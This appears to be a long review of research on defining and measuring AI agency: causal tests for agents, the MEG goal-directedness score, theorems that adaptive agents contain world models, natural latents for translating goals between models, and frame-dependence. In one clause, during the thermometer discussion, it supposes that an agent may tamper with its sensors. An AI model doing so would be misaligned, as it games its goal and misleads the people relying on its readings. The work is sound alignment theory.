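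Everitt's answer about events and mechanisms is less convincing, because the modeller has to decide what counts as a round. The frozen policy heads for the side where the cheese was last time. If each trip is a round, the policy's rule for the next trip changes when the household moves the cheese, so the test counts the policy as an agent. If each round is instead a run of 1,000 trips that starts with an empty memory, the policy has the same rule in every run ("go where the cheese was last time"), and the previous position of the cheese is just an observation. No arrow leads to the decision rule, so the test finds no agent. Since the events are the same in both models, the condition that Kenton and colleagues added to their abstract, "given a set of variables", would have to include a choice of rounds.

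That choice is fairly natural for a system in training, because the software defines the episodes and records each change to the policy. Everitt's reply works well for such systems. Carey's objection still stands for an ant, because its life isn't divided into episodes.

In the same discussion, Everitt said the work's main value was conceptual. He said an algorithm that could list every agent in an environment was "not possible, at least not yet", but that it helped to know the experiment could be run in principle. The recommender and actor-critic examples support his view, since thought experiments were enough to expose mistakes in published or plausible diagrams. A thought experiment still requires the modeller to separate events from mechanisms, as a real experiment does.

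## 2024 to 2026: measuring goal-directed adaptation in trained systems

The 2022 test gives a yes-or-no answer, and running it in full takes more experiments than are feasible on most trained systems. Since 2024, some of the same researchers have looked for a score they can compute, and have proved what a system must have learned about its environment if it adapts well.

### A score for goal-directedness

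MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, returned to Dennett's idea that we may treat something as having a goal if doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's choices, one assuming that the system pursues a utility function U and the other assuming that it chooses at random.

A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a system can pursue it well or badly. So for each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. This adds no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

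π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]), summed over all options d′,

where s is what the system observes and β measures how reliably it picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the best choice. With N options, the score of the actual policy π is

MEG(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(D | s) − log(1/N)],

where the expectation is over the choices that π really makes. For several decisions, the terms are added up.

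In their example, a mouse can tell whether the cheese is to its left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts the 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, against −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score depends only on how well U predicts the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score.

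The utility function U is often unknown, so one version of MEG takes the highest score over a whole class of utility functions, such as all functions of a chosen target variable. The class needs limits, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to score a language model on the text it outputs. Jørgensen and colleagues face a similar problem because they count a variable as an agent if its rule is always a best response for some utility function. Every rule is a best response if the utility is constant, so they call an agent non-trivial only if it also behaves differently in at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

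### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, the wind blows the agent one extra square up with probability 0.3. The goal is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. For the unknown-utility version of MEG, they trained a small neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

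In one experiment they extended the goal region from one square to four along the top row and the last column, and scored the optimal policy each time:

| Length of the goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They concluded that the known-utility score falls as the goal gets easier, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for the goal. The score falls up to a length of three but rises slightly at four. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts that policy better than the real goal does. At length one, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score, even though the real reward is a function of the agent's position. The network's search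 can miss the best utility function, so its result is a lower bound.

The other experiment made the policy worse by replacing some of its moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, the known-utility score was 2.4 and the unknown-utility score 26.1. With 50%, they were 0.20 and 2.9. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is surprisingly large for a policy that still makes the best move nine times out of ten. A likely reason is that π_β makes serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, while this policy's random moves are as likely to go towards the cliff as in any other direction. The score therefore depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as on how many.

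### The mouse and the toy again

MEG scores behaviour in a given model of the environment, so it doesn't distinguish the mouse from the wind-up toy in their original room. Both always go right, which is the best choice, and both score 0.69. An installed thermostat also gets the maximum score for keeping the room comfortable, although it fails the 2022 test.

MacDermott and colleagues call this the main drawback of MEG compared with the 2022 approach, and suggest that computing the score after interventions might fix it. We can test this on the toy. When the cheese moves to the left, the toy still goes right, which is now the wrong side, yet the unsigned measure gives it 0.69, the same as the mouse. Giving bad performance a negative score would distinguish them. Another solution is to pool data from the two regimes and treat the cheese's usual side as a variable the system could respond to.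 The mouse then goes to the better side every time and scores 0.69. The toy does so only half the time, so the best-fitting β is 0 and it scores 0. MEG can therefore detect adaptation, but only with data from regimes that call for different choices.

MacDermott and Everitt had both worked on "Discovering Agents", but their 2024 paper criticises it for leaving open what makes a variable a mechanism. In the example with the cheese on either side, the cheese's position can be modelled as an event that the mouse observes or as a mechanism that it adapts to. The 2022 algorithm finds an agent only in the second version, while MEG gives both the same score. This is useful when nobody can say which version is right, but MEG cannot distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some variables lie on every path from a decision to its target, the decision is at least as goal-directed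 towards those variables as towards the target. The mouse scores as highly for its position as for the cheese, and only an experiment such as the cheese dispenser shows which of them it wants for its own sake.

MEG is also not a way to find agents from a passive record, because computing it requires running other policies in the environment.

### Agents that adapt must know causes

MacDermott and colleagues, in their post about Mr Jones and his garden, had suggested measuring how effective an adaptation is by the agent's regret, the expected utility it loses by not choosing the best policy. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent with low regret under enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

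The garden from the start of this report can illustrate the proof. Suppose a gambler bets on whether the grass is green and wins 1 for a correct bet. We tell the gambler that someone has turned the sprinkler off and that, with probability 1 − q, someone has also painted the grass green. The grass is then green with probability 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q. A gambler who bets optimally says "green" when q is small and "not green" when q is large, and changes over at q = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. An observer who sees only the bets can find this point by trying many values of q, and can work backwards from it:

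P(G = 1 | do(S = 0)) = 1 − 1/(2 × 0.714) = 0.3.

Records of the undisturbed garden do not contain this probability, but the gambler must have known it, or something equivalent, to change bets at the right point. Richens and Everitt repeat the procedure for each variable in turn until they have the whole causal graph and all its probabilities.

The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The decision doesn't affect anything else that matters for the utility, as in betting or medical diagnosis.
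- No single policy is best in every possible environment.
- The observer knows the utility function and which variables there are.
- The observer knows what the agent would do after every "local" intervention, which changes a variable's value without looking at any other variable, and after every random mixture of such interventions.

If the agent is optimal, an observer can recover the causal graph and the joint distribution of all variables upstream of the utility for almost all decision problems. The exceptions require exact numerical coincidences. If the agent has some regret, the recovered graph may miss weak causal links, and the recovered probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to the regret when it is small. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for each of these changes.

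The first assumption excludes the mouse and the firm, whose choices affect their environments. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof. The last assumption is harder to meet. An agent that handles ten kinds of change well may know very little about the causes behind an eleventh.

Richens and Everitt's agent is also told what has changed and must respond without practice, like a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, whereas the mouse in the 2022 test can take many episodes to relearn. The mouse's new behaviour shows that the old and new data together were enough to find a good policy. It does not show that the mouse understood the room before the cheese moved, so passing the 2022 test does not prove that an agent has a causal model.

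### Agents with many goals must know transitions

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) varied the goal instead of the environment. Their environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a goal as an input. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach the workshop, then press the switch", and can offer alternatives. A goal's depth n is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ achieves any goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

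The observer learns about the environment by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot on an icy floor ends up where it intended with probability 0.75. The observer tells it to start with one action if it wants to aim for at most k successful steps in 100 attempts, and with another if it wants to aim for more than k. A good agent picks whichever result is likelier. As k rises, its first action changes at around k = 75, which gives the observer an estimate of 0.75. Repeating this for every state and action yields a complete set of transition probabilities, each with an error of at most

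√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability. For P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.065 at depth 101 and 0.020 at depth 1,001. For rare events the error can be many times larger than P itself, so an agent may be good at long tasks and still know little about unlikely accidents. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not know any of these probabilities, and nothing about them can be recovered from its policy.

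Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see the whole state. For random policies, the proof needs δ to be below ½, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The paper also showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough for deterministic policies, and that the error then shrinks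 faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

Cifuentes points out that the theorem's extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals still refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it. Since there is no deadline, it can move at random after its first choice until the required transitions happen. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking time might make the result false, and that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

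### What kind of model an observer recovers

Both results concern information contained in a policy, and neither shows that the agent uses a model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

Transition probabilities don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, and an agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing the direction of causation. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

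This difference matters for values about people. The 2025 theorem yields one matrix of transition probabilities for each action, in a single regime. De Blanc's method compared models of this kind, and it could swap the firm and the till without penalty. An agent could therefore have an excellent world model in the 2025 sense with nothing in it that marks the firm as a decision-maker. The causal theorem recovers more, but its graph has no mechanism variables. The graph would represent the firm's pricing rule as an ordinary equation, as it would the till's. The rule's dependence on customers would appear only if the observer had included customers' price sensitivity among the variables.

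In both cases the observer supplies the list of states or variables. The 2025 paper aims to recover the environment's true dynamics rather than the agent's subjective model. It also shows that the same algorithm would recover the agent's own probabilities if the agent acts consistently with its beliefs, but these probabilities would still refer to the observer's states. Neither theorem shows which concepts the agent itself uses, so an ontology shift inside the agent could go unnoticed as long as the agent kept performing well.

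### How far past behaviour predicts future behaviour

An observer who has seen an agent in only a few environments can recover much less. Suppose two mice have learned only that going right brings cheese 70% of the time and going left brings it 30% of the time. One believes the floor usually takes it where it chose to go and the cheese is usually on the right. The other believes the floor usually takes it to the opposite side and the cheese is usually on the left. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the mice have experienced, and both mice always go right.

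Both mice now learn that the cheese will be on the right in 90% of future episodes. The first mouse keeps going right, while the second switches to the left. Both are competent and want the cheese, and their past behaviour is identical, so no observer could have predicted the difference from it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied this problem in general. They assumed that a world model guides the agent, and derived bounds on the agent's behaviour in an environment where nobody has observed it.

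This is consistent with the two theorems, which assume that the observer can ask about a huge range of changes or goals, but it limits their use in safety testing. An evaluator usually has results from some environments and wants to know about others. Good performance in the first set is compatible with several world models that would lead to different actions in the second.

### Language models and adaptation within a conversation

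The experiments on MEG and on the 2025 theorem used small simulated environments. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach with language models, measuring how fully they use their abilities to pursue a given goal. The study estimated each model's abilities from subtasks, then tested whether the model applied them in longer tasks that required it to gather information, exert mental effort and carry out a plan. For instance, a model might measure objects carefully when that is its only task, but guess their sizes when measuring is one step in a longer task.

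They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from performance. Prompts meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, so these results are a historical baseline. The evaluation differs from the 2022 test, because a model could use all its abilities and still follow a rule that would not change if its actions had different effects.

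Whether a language model with fixed weights passes the 2022 test depends on how we describe a conversation, just as the result for a frozen policy with a memory depends on what counts as a round. Suppose the firm lets a language model set its price. The instructions at the start of the conversation describe how customers respond to prices, and the unit cost is 20. Without retraining, the model charges 60 when b = 1 and 35 when b = 2, as the firm would. If the decision rule is the whole mapping from text to answers, which the weights fix, the instructions are just an observation and the test finds no agent. If the decision rule is the mapping from each day's cost to a price under given instructions, it changes from 50 + c/2 to 25 + c/2 when b goes from 1 to 2, and the model may be an agent.

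The second description seems better when the instructions contain a lasting fact about the environment and the model then makes many decisions while that fact holds. It also matches how Richens and Everitt define adaptation, since their agent receives the change as an input and chooses its policy accordingly. A deployed model with fixed weights could therefore still be an agent, as long as it can find out about a change from its context.

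Changing its prices would not be enough, however, because a till with two stored formulas and a switch for b would do the same. To find out whether the model responds for the sake of profit, an experimenter could tell it that a random draw will replace whatever price it names. Under the 2022 conditions, a model that set prices only for their effects would have no reason to keep adjusting them. In practice it might keep adjusting them because it takes the request for a good price as its task, or because it doesn't believe what it has been told. The experimenter would have to actually replace the prices and let the model see the results.

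A more practical test would use many changes that are unlikely to have appeared in the model's training, such as a rival that copies its prices or customers who buy more when the price rises. The till would need a new formula for each one. The causal theorem may extend to decisions that affect their environment, as its authors expect. If it does, a system that kept its regret low across a wide enough range of such changes would have to contain a causal model of the market, whether or not its instructions count as an observation.

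## 2025: which concepts are guaranteed to translate between world models

De Blanc chose the map between two models that made their predictions agree as closely as possible, but more than one map may do so. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when a reasoner can be sure that a concept in its own model has a counterpart in another model, without knowing what the other model looks like.

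Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that would guarantee that concepts in one model match concepts in another. They started from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known, which is that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have completely different internal structures. But in practice, concepts seem to converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before they heard the words. Researchers also find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks.

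### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models agree on the probabilities of two observables, X₁ and X₂, which are typically separate regions of space or stretches of time. To explain the observables, Alice's model uses a latent variable A and Bob's uses a latent variable B. Nobody observes these latents directly, and they may have nothing obvious in common.

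A latent mediates between the observables if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) P(X₂ | A).

X₁ then gives no information about X₂ beyond what the latent already gives. Wentworth and Lorell require this of both A and B, because a good model should explain why its observables are related.

A latent A is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A latent is natural if it both mediates and is redundant.

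Temperature is their standard example. It is redundant in a gas at equilibrium because every chunk has the same temperature, which a careful measurement of any one chunk reveals. It also mediates between chunks that are far enough apart, because once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one chunk gives no further information about the motion in the other.

### Why translation is guaranteed

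The central theorem in *Natural Latents* is that a mediator B determines every redundant variable A. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ each contain the value of A, and B accounts for everything they share, so B must contain the value of A too.

The exact case has a short proof. Suppose that A is redundant and B mediates, and fix B at some value b. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal A, so they are always equal to each other. If A could take two values, with probabilities r and 1 − r, two independent copies of it would differ with probability 2r(1 − r). They never differ, so r must be 0 or 1. Each value of B therefore determines the value of A.

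Therefore, if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use. If both are natural, each determines the other, so they are the same variable under different names.

The guarantee also fails without redundancy. X₁ always mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once X₁ is known, it has no remaining variation that could correlate with X₂. The same holds for X₂, so Bob could use either observable as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each observable must determine it, which is the definition of redundancy. So if both latents mediate, translation is guaranteed if and only if Alice's latent is natural.

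A goal stated in terms of a natural latent can be translated exactly into another model. If Alice assigns utility U(a) to each value a, and g is the function that takes B to A, then Bob's model can use U′(b) = U(g(b)). This needs no averaging, because g sends each b to a single a. The map is also unique. Bob can find g(b) by simulating X₁ with his latent set to b and applying Alice's rule f₁ to the result. A map that swapped two of Alice's values would contradict the simulation, whereas de Blanc's sum does not distinguish the correct map from one that swaps the firm and the till.

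This could solve de Blanc's opening problem, in which an agent wants to keep a region at a certain temperature and then adopts a model without atoms, but only if the observables mean the same thing in both models. In the standard example, the observables are the low-level states of chunks of gas. A classical physicist would describe those states with atoms, so the descriptions would need translating first. The agent could use long series of thermometer readings instead, but an exact natural latent would then be a function of the readings, and de Blanc had rejected goals about readings because an agent may tamper with its sensors. The agent could value Bob's variable for the gas rather than the readings, but the theorem covers only the probabilities on which the two models agree. If they agree only about sensors that nobody has touched, the theorem doesn't determine how to interpret a thermometer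 held over a flame.

Agreement on predictions is a strong assumption, since people often replace a model because it predicted badly, as in de Blanc's corridor. Wentworth and Lorell partly allow for this, because X₁ and X₂ need not include everything the reasoners observe. They suggest that a scientist who wants a concept to outlast the current theory should look for natural latents over the parts of the world the theory already predicts correctly.

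### Approximate natural latents

Exact natural latents are rare. One exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observables are independent once that shared value is known. A constant qualifies if the observables are already independent, but it carries no information. Most interesting cases meet the conditions only approximately, so the theorem needs a version that allows for approximation errors.

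Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits. The entropy H(A | X₁) is the uncertainty about A that remains once X₁ is known. It is 0 if A is certain and 1 bit if A is as uncertain as a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the larger of H(A | X₁) and H(A | X₂). The mediation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and one in which the observables are independent given B. The theorem then becomes

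H(A | B) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same one. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias determines that median to within about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate reduces this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

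Whether a quantity is redundant depends heavily on how the observables are grouped. A single roll of a loaded die gives little information about its bias, so the bias is far from redundant over 1,000 separate rolls. It becomes nearly redundant if X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ is the rest, because both give about the same estimate.

In the temperature example, the entropy condition can hold only for a rounded temperature, because temperature is continuous and no chunk of gas determines all of its decimal places. But two chunks at "about 20 degrees" are both slightly above 20 or both slightly below it, so rounding leaves some dependence between them. Coarser rounding reduces the redundancy error but increases the mediation error, so the theorem is useful only if some degree of rounding keeps both small.

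An earlier version of the theory used stochastic natural latents, whose value can remain partly random even when the observables are known. Wentworth and Lorell explain in a post also titled *Natural Latents* that these gave less satisfying guarantees of stability and required an awkward caveat throughout. They later proved that a deterministic natural latent exists wherever a stochastic one does, so the simpler definition covers more cases than it first appeared to.

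### What an efficient predictor keeps

The translation theorem doesn't specify which latents a learner will have. An older theory describes the least that a perfect predictor must remember. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories in the same class if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. Each class is a minimal predictive state. They call the classes "causal states", but say they mean "causal" only in the very weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another.

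One example is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in runs of even length. After an even number of 1s, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after an odd number it has to be another 1. Nothing else about the past helps predict what comes next, so there are two minimal predictive states, "even so far" and "odd so far".

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that these states predict as well as the complete history and that no equally good set of states needs less memory. Any other set that predicts as well must subdivide these states, apart from histories of probability zero. This is also a kind of translation guarantee, because if Bob's states are classes of histories and he predicts as well as possible, his current state determines the minimal predictive state.

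The guarantee is narrower than the one for natural latents. If X₁ is the past and X₂ is the future, a minimal predictive state always mediates between them, and the past always determines it, but it is a natural latent only if the future also determines it. In the sequence with even runs, the future does determine it, because we can tell from the number of 1s before the next 0 whether the length of the current run is even or odd so far.

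In a sequence that never has two 0s in a row and in which 0 and 1 are equally likely after a 1, the minimal predictive state is the last symbol. If the next symbol is 1, the last one could have been either 0 or 1. Alice might use the last symbol as her latent, and Bob might use the next one. Both latents mediate, but neither determines the other.

*What Is a Macrostate?*, a paper on the same theory, describes the aim as making the best possible predictions while assuming as little structure as possible. Assuming little structure is usually good in a model, but here it removes the difference between the mouse and the wind-up toy. In their original room, where the cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, the two behave identically. Once the mouse has settled, no history of either changes the probabilities for the next episode, so all their histories belong to one state. A learner that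 keeps only minimal predictive states therefore doesn't need to record which of the two it is watching. If someone valued the mouse and the toy differently, the learner's model would still merge them, as in the earlier example of the painting and its copy.

### Treating the regime as an input

Shalizi and Crutchfield assumed that the statistics of the process stay the same over time and that the observer's only information is the process's past. A change of regime breaks the first assumption if it happens only once, and an experimenter who announces the change breaks the second. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extended the theory to systems that receive inputs. A history now records both inputs and outputs, and two histories are in the same state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible sequence of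 future inputs. They proved that these states, too, are unique and predict as well as possible with the least memory.

One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples is a device that outputs 1 only if its current and previous inputs are both 0. It needs two states to remember the previous input. If the input is always 1, only one state ever occurs, the device always outputs 0, and its measured complexity is 0 bits. If a fair coin supplies the inputs, both states are equally common and the complexity is 1 bit. A broken device that can only output 0 would look the same as long as the input stayed at 1. More generally, they note that knowing how a system transforms one input process is not enough to identify the system, because infinitely many others would transform it in the same way.

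The mouse and the toy fit this pattern if we treat q as the input. The toy has a single state whatever happens to the cheese, because it never uses its past. The mouse needs at least two states: one in which it has learned to go right and one in which it has learned to go left. As long as q is 0.9, the mouse stays in the first state, so we never observe the second.

Suppose instead that an observer doesn't know which of them is in the room. A record taken entirely at q = 0.9 still cannot settle the question, but the observer's model now has to allow for two different responses to q = 0.1. After a settled episode at q = 0.1, the histories fall into two states, one for the mouse and one for the toy. (Barnett and Crutchfield mostly study systems for which one long run is typical of all runs. A room with the same unknown occupant forever is not such a system, although their definition still applies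 to it.)

### When "mouse or toy" becomes a natural latent

The following calculation applies the translation theorem to the mouse and the toy, and does not come from Wentworth and Lorell's paper. Let Z be "mouse" or "toy", with even odds, and suppose that the same occupant produces two batches of episodes, X₁ and X₂. The experimenter fixes the schedule of regimes in advance and starts recording only after the mouse has had time to adapt to each one. Once we know Z, the episodes are independent of one another, so Z mediates exactly. Whether Z is a natural latent then depends on how well a single batch reveals it:

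| What each batch contains | Uncertainty about Z after one batch |
|---|---|
| Any number of episodes at q = 0.9 | 1 bit |
| One settled episode at q = 0.1, with only success recorded | 0.88 bits |
| 50 settled episodes at q = 0.1, with only success recorded | at most 0.013 bits |
| One settled episode at q = 0.1, with the choice recorded | 0 bits |

With q fixed at 0.9, every record is as probable for the mouse as for the toy, so redundancy fails completely, even with longer batches. The two batches are independent of each other, so Bob can predict both perfectly without a latent, and his model then has no counterpart to Alice's distinction between mouse and toy.

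In a settled episode at q = 0.1, the mouse goes left and the toy goes right. If each batch includes such an episode and records the choice, either batch alone determines Z, so Z is an exact natural latent. If another reasoner agrees with Alice's predictions and has a latent that explains why the two batches are related, that latent must determine whether the occupant is the mouse or the toy. This holds even if the reasoner doesn't call the occupant an agent or think of it as a thing.

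The remaining cases record only whether the occupant found the cheese. At q = 0.1, the mouse succeeds with probability 0.70 and the toy with probability 0.30. For two equally likely hypotheses, the entropy that remains is at most the sum of √(P(record | mouse) × P(record | toy)) over all possible records. For one episode, this is

√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.3 × 0.7) = 2√0.21 ≈ 0.917.

The episodes are independent, so the bound for n episodes is (2√0.21)ⁿ, which is about 0.013 bits after 50. The theorem's bound is twice this, so if Bob's latent mediates exactly, it leaves at most about 0.026 bits of uncertainty about Z. Adding episodes at q = 0.9 would not lower the bound, since both occupants succeed equally often there.

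The calculation assumes that Alice and Bob agree about what happens at q = 0.1. If Bob learned his model in a household that never moves its cheese, he may have no opinion about this, or a wrong one. But his model does not need to include a hidden occupant explicitly. If he predicts the second batch by looking up the first, his stored record of the first batch serves as a latent, and we can calculate Z from it.

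The even odds also matter. If only one room in a hundred contained a mouse, the uncertainty about Z would be 0.08 bits before anyone looked. A translation accurate to within 0.1 bits could then carry no information about the mouse. Anyone who cares about something rare would have to compare the error with the initial uncertainty.

The regimes in the batches also determine which distinctions translate. The toy on the bending floor matches the mouse at both q = 0.9 and q = 0.1, so batches that vary only q leave one bit of uncertainty about which of the two is present. If each batch also includes a settled episode with the ice reversed and the cheese still usually on the right, one recorded choice can distinguish them. In general, "agent" is guaranteed to translate only as far as the agreed predictions cover regimes where agents and other systems behave differently.

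### Translatable distinctions and valued ones

The theorem applies to anything that meets its conditions, whether or not it matters to anyone. If each batch recorded only the occupant's colour, that colour would be a natural latent over the two batches. If each batch also included a recorded choice from a settled episode at q = 0.1, the natural latent would be the combination of colour and "mouse or toy". The world has a vast number of natural latents. Some are natural over much larger regions of space and time than others, but ranking them by size doesn't show which ones people value. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that reasoners who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, over which parts of the world.

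People may also value distinctions that are not natural latents. For example, an owner who prefers an original painting to a perfect copy cares about the painting's history. If no observation shared by the two models reveals that history, the new model isn't guaranteed to contain it. The preference isn't necessarily mistaken just because it depends on more than the shared observables.

A distinction that translates may also only approximate the one people care about. Someone might value the mouse more than the toy because the mouse can suffer. A robot that relearned where the cheese was as quickly as the mouse would produce the same batches, so it would be classed with the mouse. Alice could be certain that "adapts to the cheese" translates into Bob's model and still not know whether Bob can tell which occupants feel pain.

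## 2025 to 2026: whether an agent remains an agent when the variables change

The 2022 test takes a model's variables as given. An ontology shift changes those variables, so it can change the test's labels even when the environment stays the same. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer, which counts as a chance event, a decision or a utility depending on which other variables the modeller includes.

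### One thermometer in three models

A designer draws a blueprint (B), a workshop builds a thermometer from it (T), and the thermometer's readings are correct or not (C). To add detail to the example, suppose the workshop builds a Celsius thermometer from blueprint 1 and a Fahrenheit one from blueprint 2. A reading is correct if it is on the official scale. That scale is Celsius, so the designer draws blueprint 1. If the workshop reversed its convention, the designer would draw blueprint 2. The same would happen if Fahrenheit became the official scale.

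Modellers who include different variables get different labels:

| Variables included | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | decision | chance | utility |
| T and C | – | decision | utility |
| B and T | decision | utility | – |

The middle row is correct even though a workshop that follows a convention makes no decisions, because, as Kenton and colleagues explain, T̃ stands for different things in the different models. If the model includes the blueprint, T̃ is the workshop's convention, which stays the same when the official scale changes. Without the blueprint, T̃ is the distribution of thermometers that leave the workshop, which combines the convention with the designer's rule and does change with the official scale. In general, omitting a decision from a model moves the label "decision" to its direct effects, and omitting a utility moves the label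 "utility" to its direct causes.

All three models contain an agent, but they differ in which event is its choice and what the choice is for. A model with only T would contain no agent, because the test requires an arrow between two mechanisms.

### The case for frame-dependence

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this kind of relativity is unavoidable. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and break it down into four properties, based on earlier work by Barandiaran and others. They argue that each property depends on a choice that the system itself does not settle:

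- **Individuality.** An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. An engineer can likewise draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and the program's optimal policy may depend on which.
- **Source of action.** A bird that flaps its wings is the source of its action, while a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not. For this property Abel and colleagues rely on the 2022 test, whose answer depends on the choice of variables.
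- **Normativity.** An agent has a goal. But a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal of doing so, and a utility function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Only a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, can exclude such cases.
- **Adaptivity.** An agent's outputs respond to its inputs. If a policy always maps the same input to the same output, one observer may say that it adapts, because its outputs vary, and another that it does not, because the mapping is fixed.

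A reference frame specifies all four choices. Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to future work.

Their examples show that plausible frames can give different answers about the same system, but within a frame the answer doesn't depend on the observer's preferences. A passenger walking forward in a train moving at 100 km/h can have a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both are facts. Similarly, once we have fixed the mouse's three variables and what counts as a round, moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule but not the toy's.

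*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) gives much the same reply for a different definition of agency. It defines an agent as something that can keep itself within safe limits, remains recognisable as an object over time, and whose actions affect what lies outside it. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on how coarsely we describe it and over what period. The paper denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because these choices are part of specifying the level of description, and it compares systems only under matching choices.

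Some frames may also be better than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that we could choose between them by how well they predict or explain. This would help only if the predictions had to cover more than one regime, because as long as the cheese stays where it is, we could predict the mouse's behavior perfectly with a frame that treats it as a wind-up toy.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different worry, that if an outside agent must draw the boundary between a system and its environment, another agent must draw that agent's boundary, and so on. This seems less serious for the 2022 test, because the result of moving the cheese does not depend on who chose the variables.

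Physicists have a rule for converting speeds between frames, which in the train example is to add 100. Without a similar rule for agents, we can't tell whether "the blueprint is a decision" and "the thermometer is a decision" describe the same facts. Jørgensen and colleagues provide such a rule for mechanised models.

### Agents and abstractions

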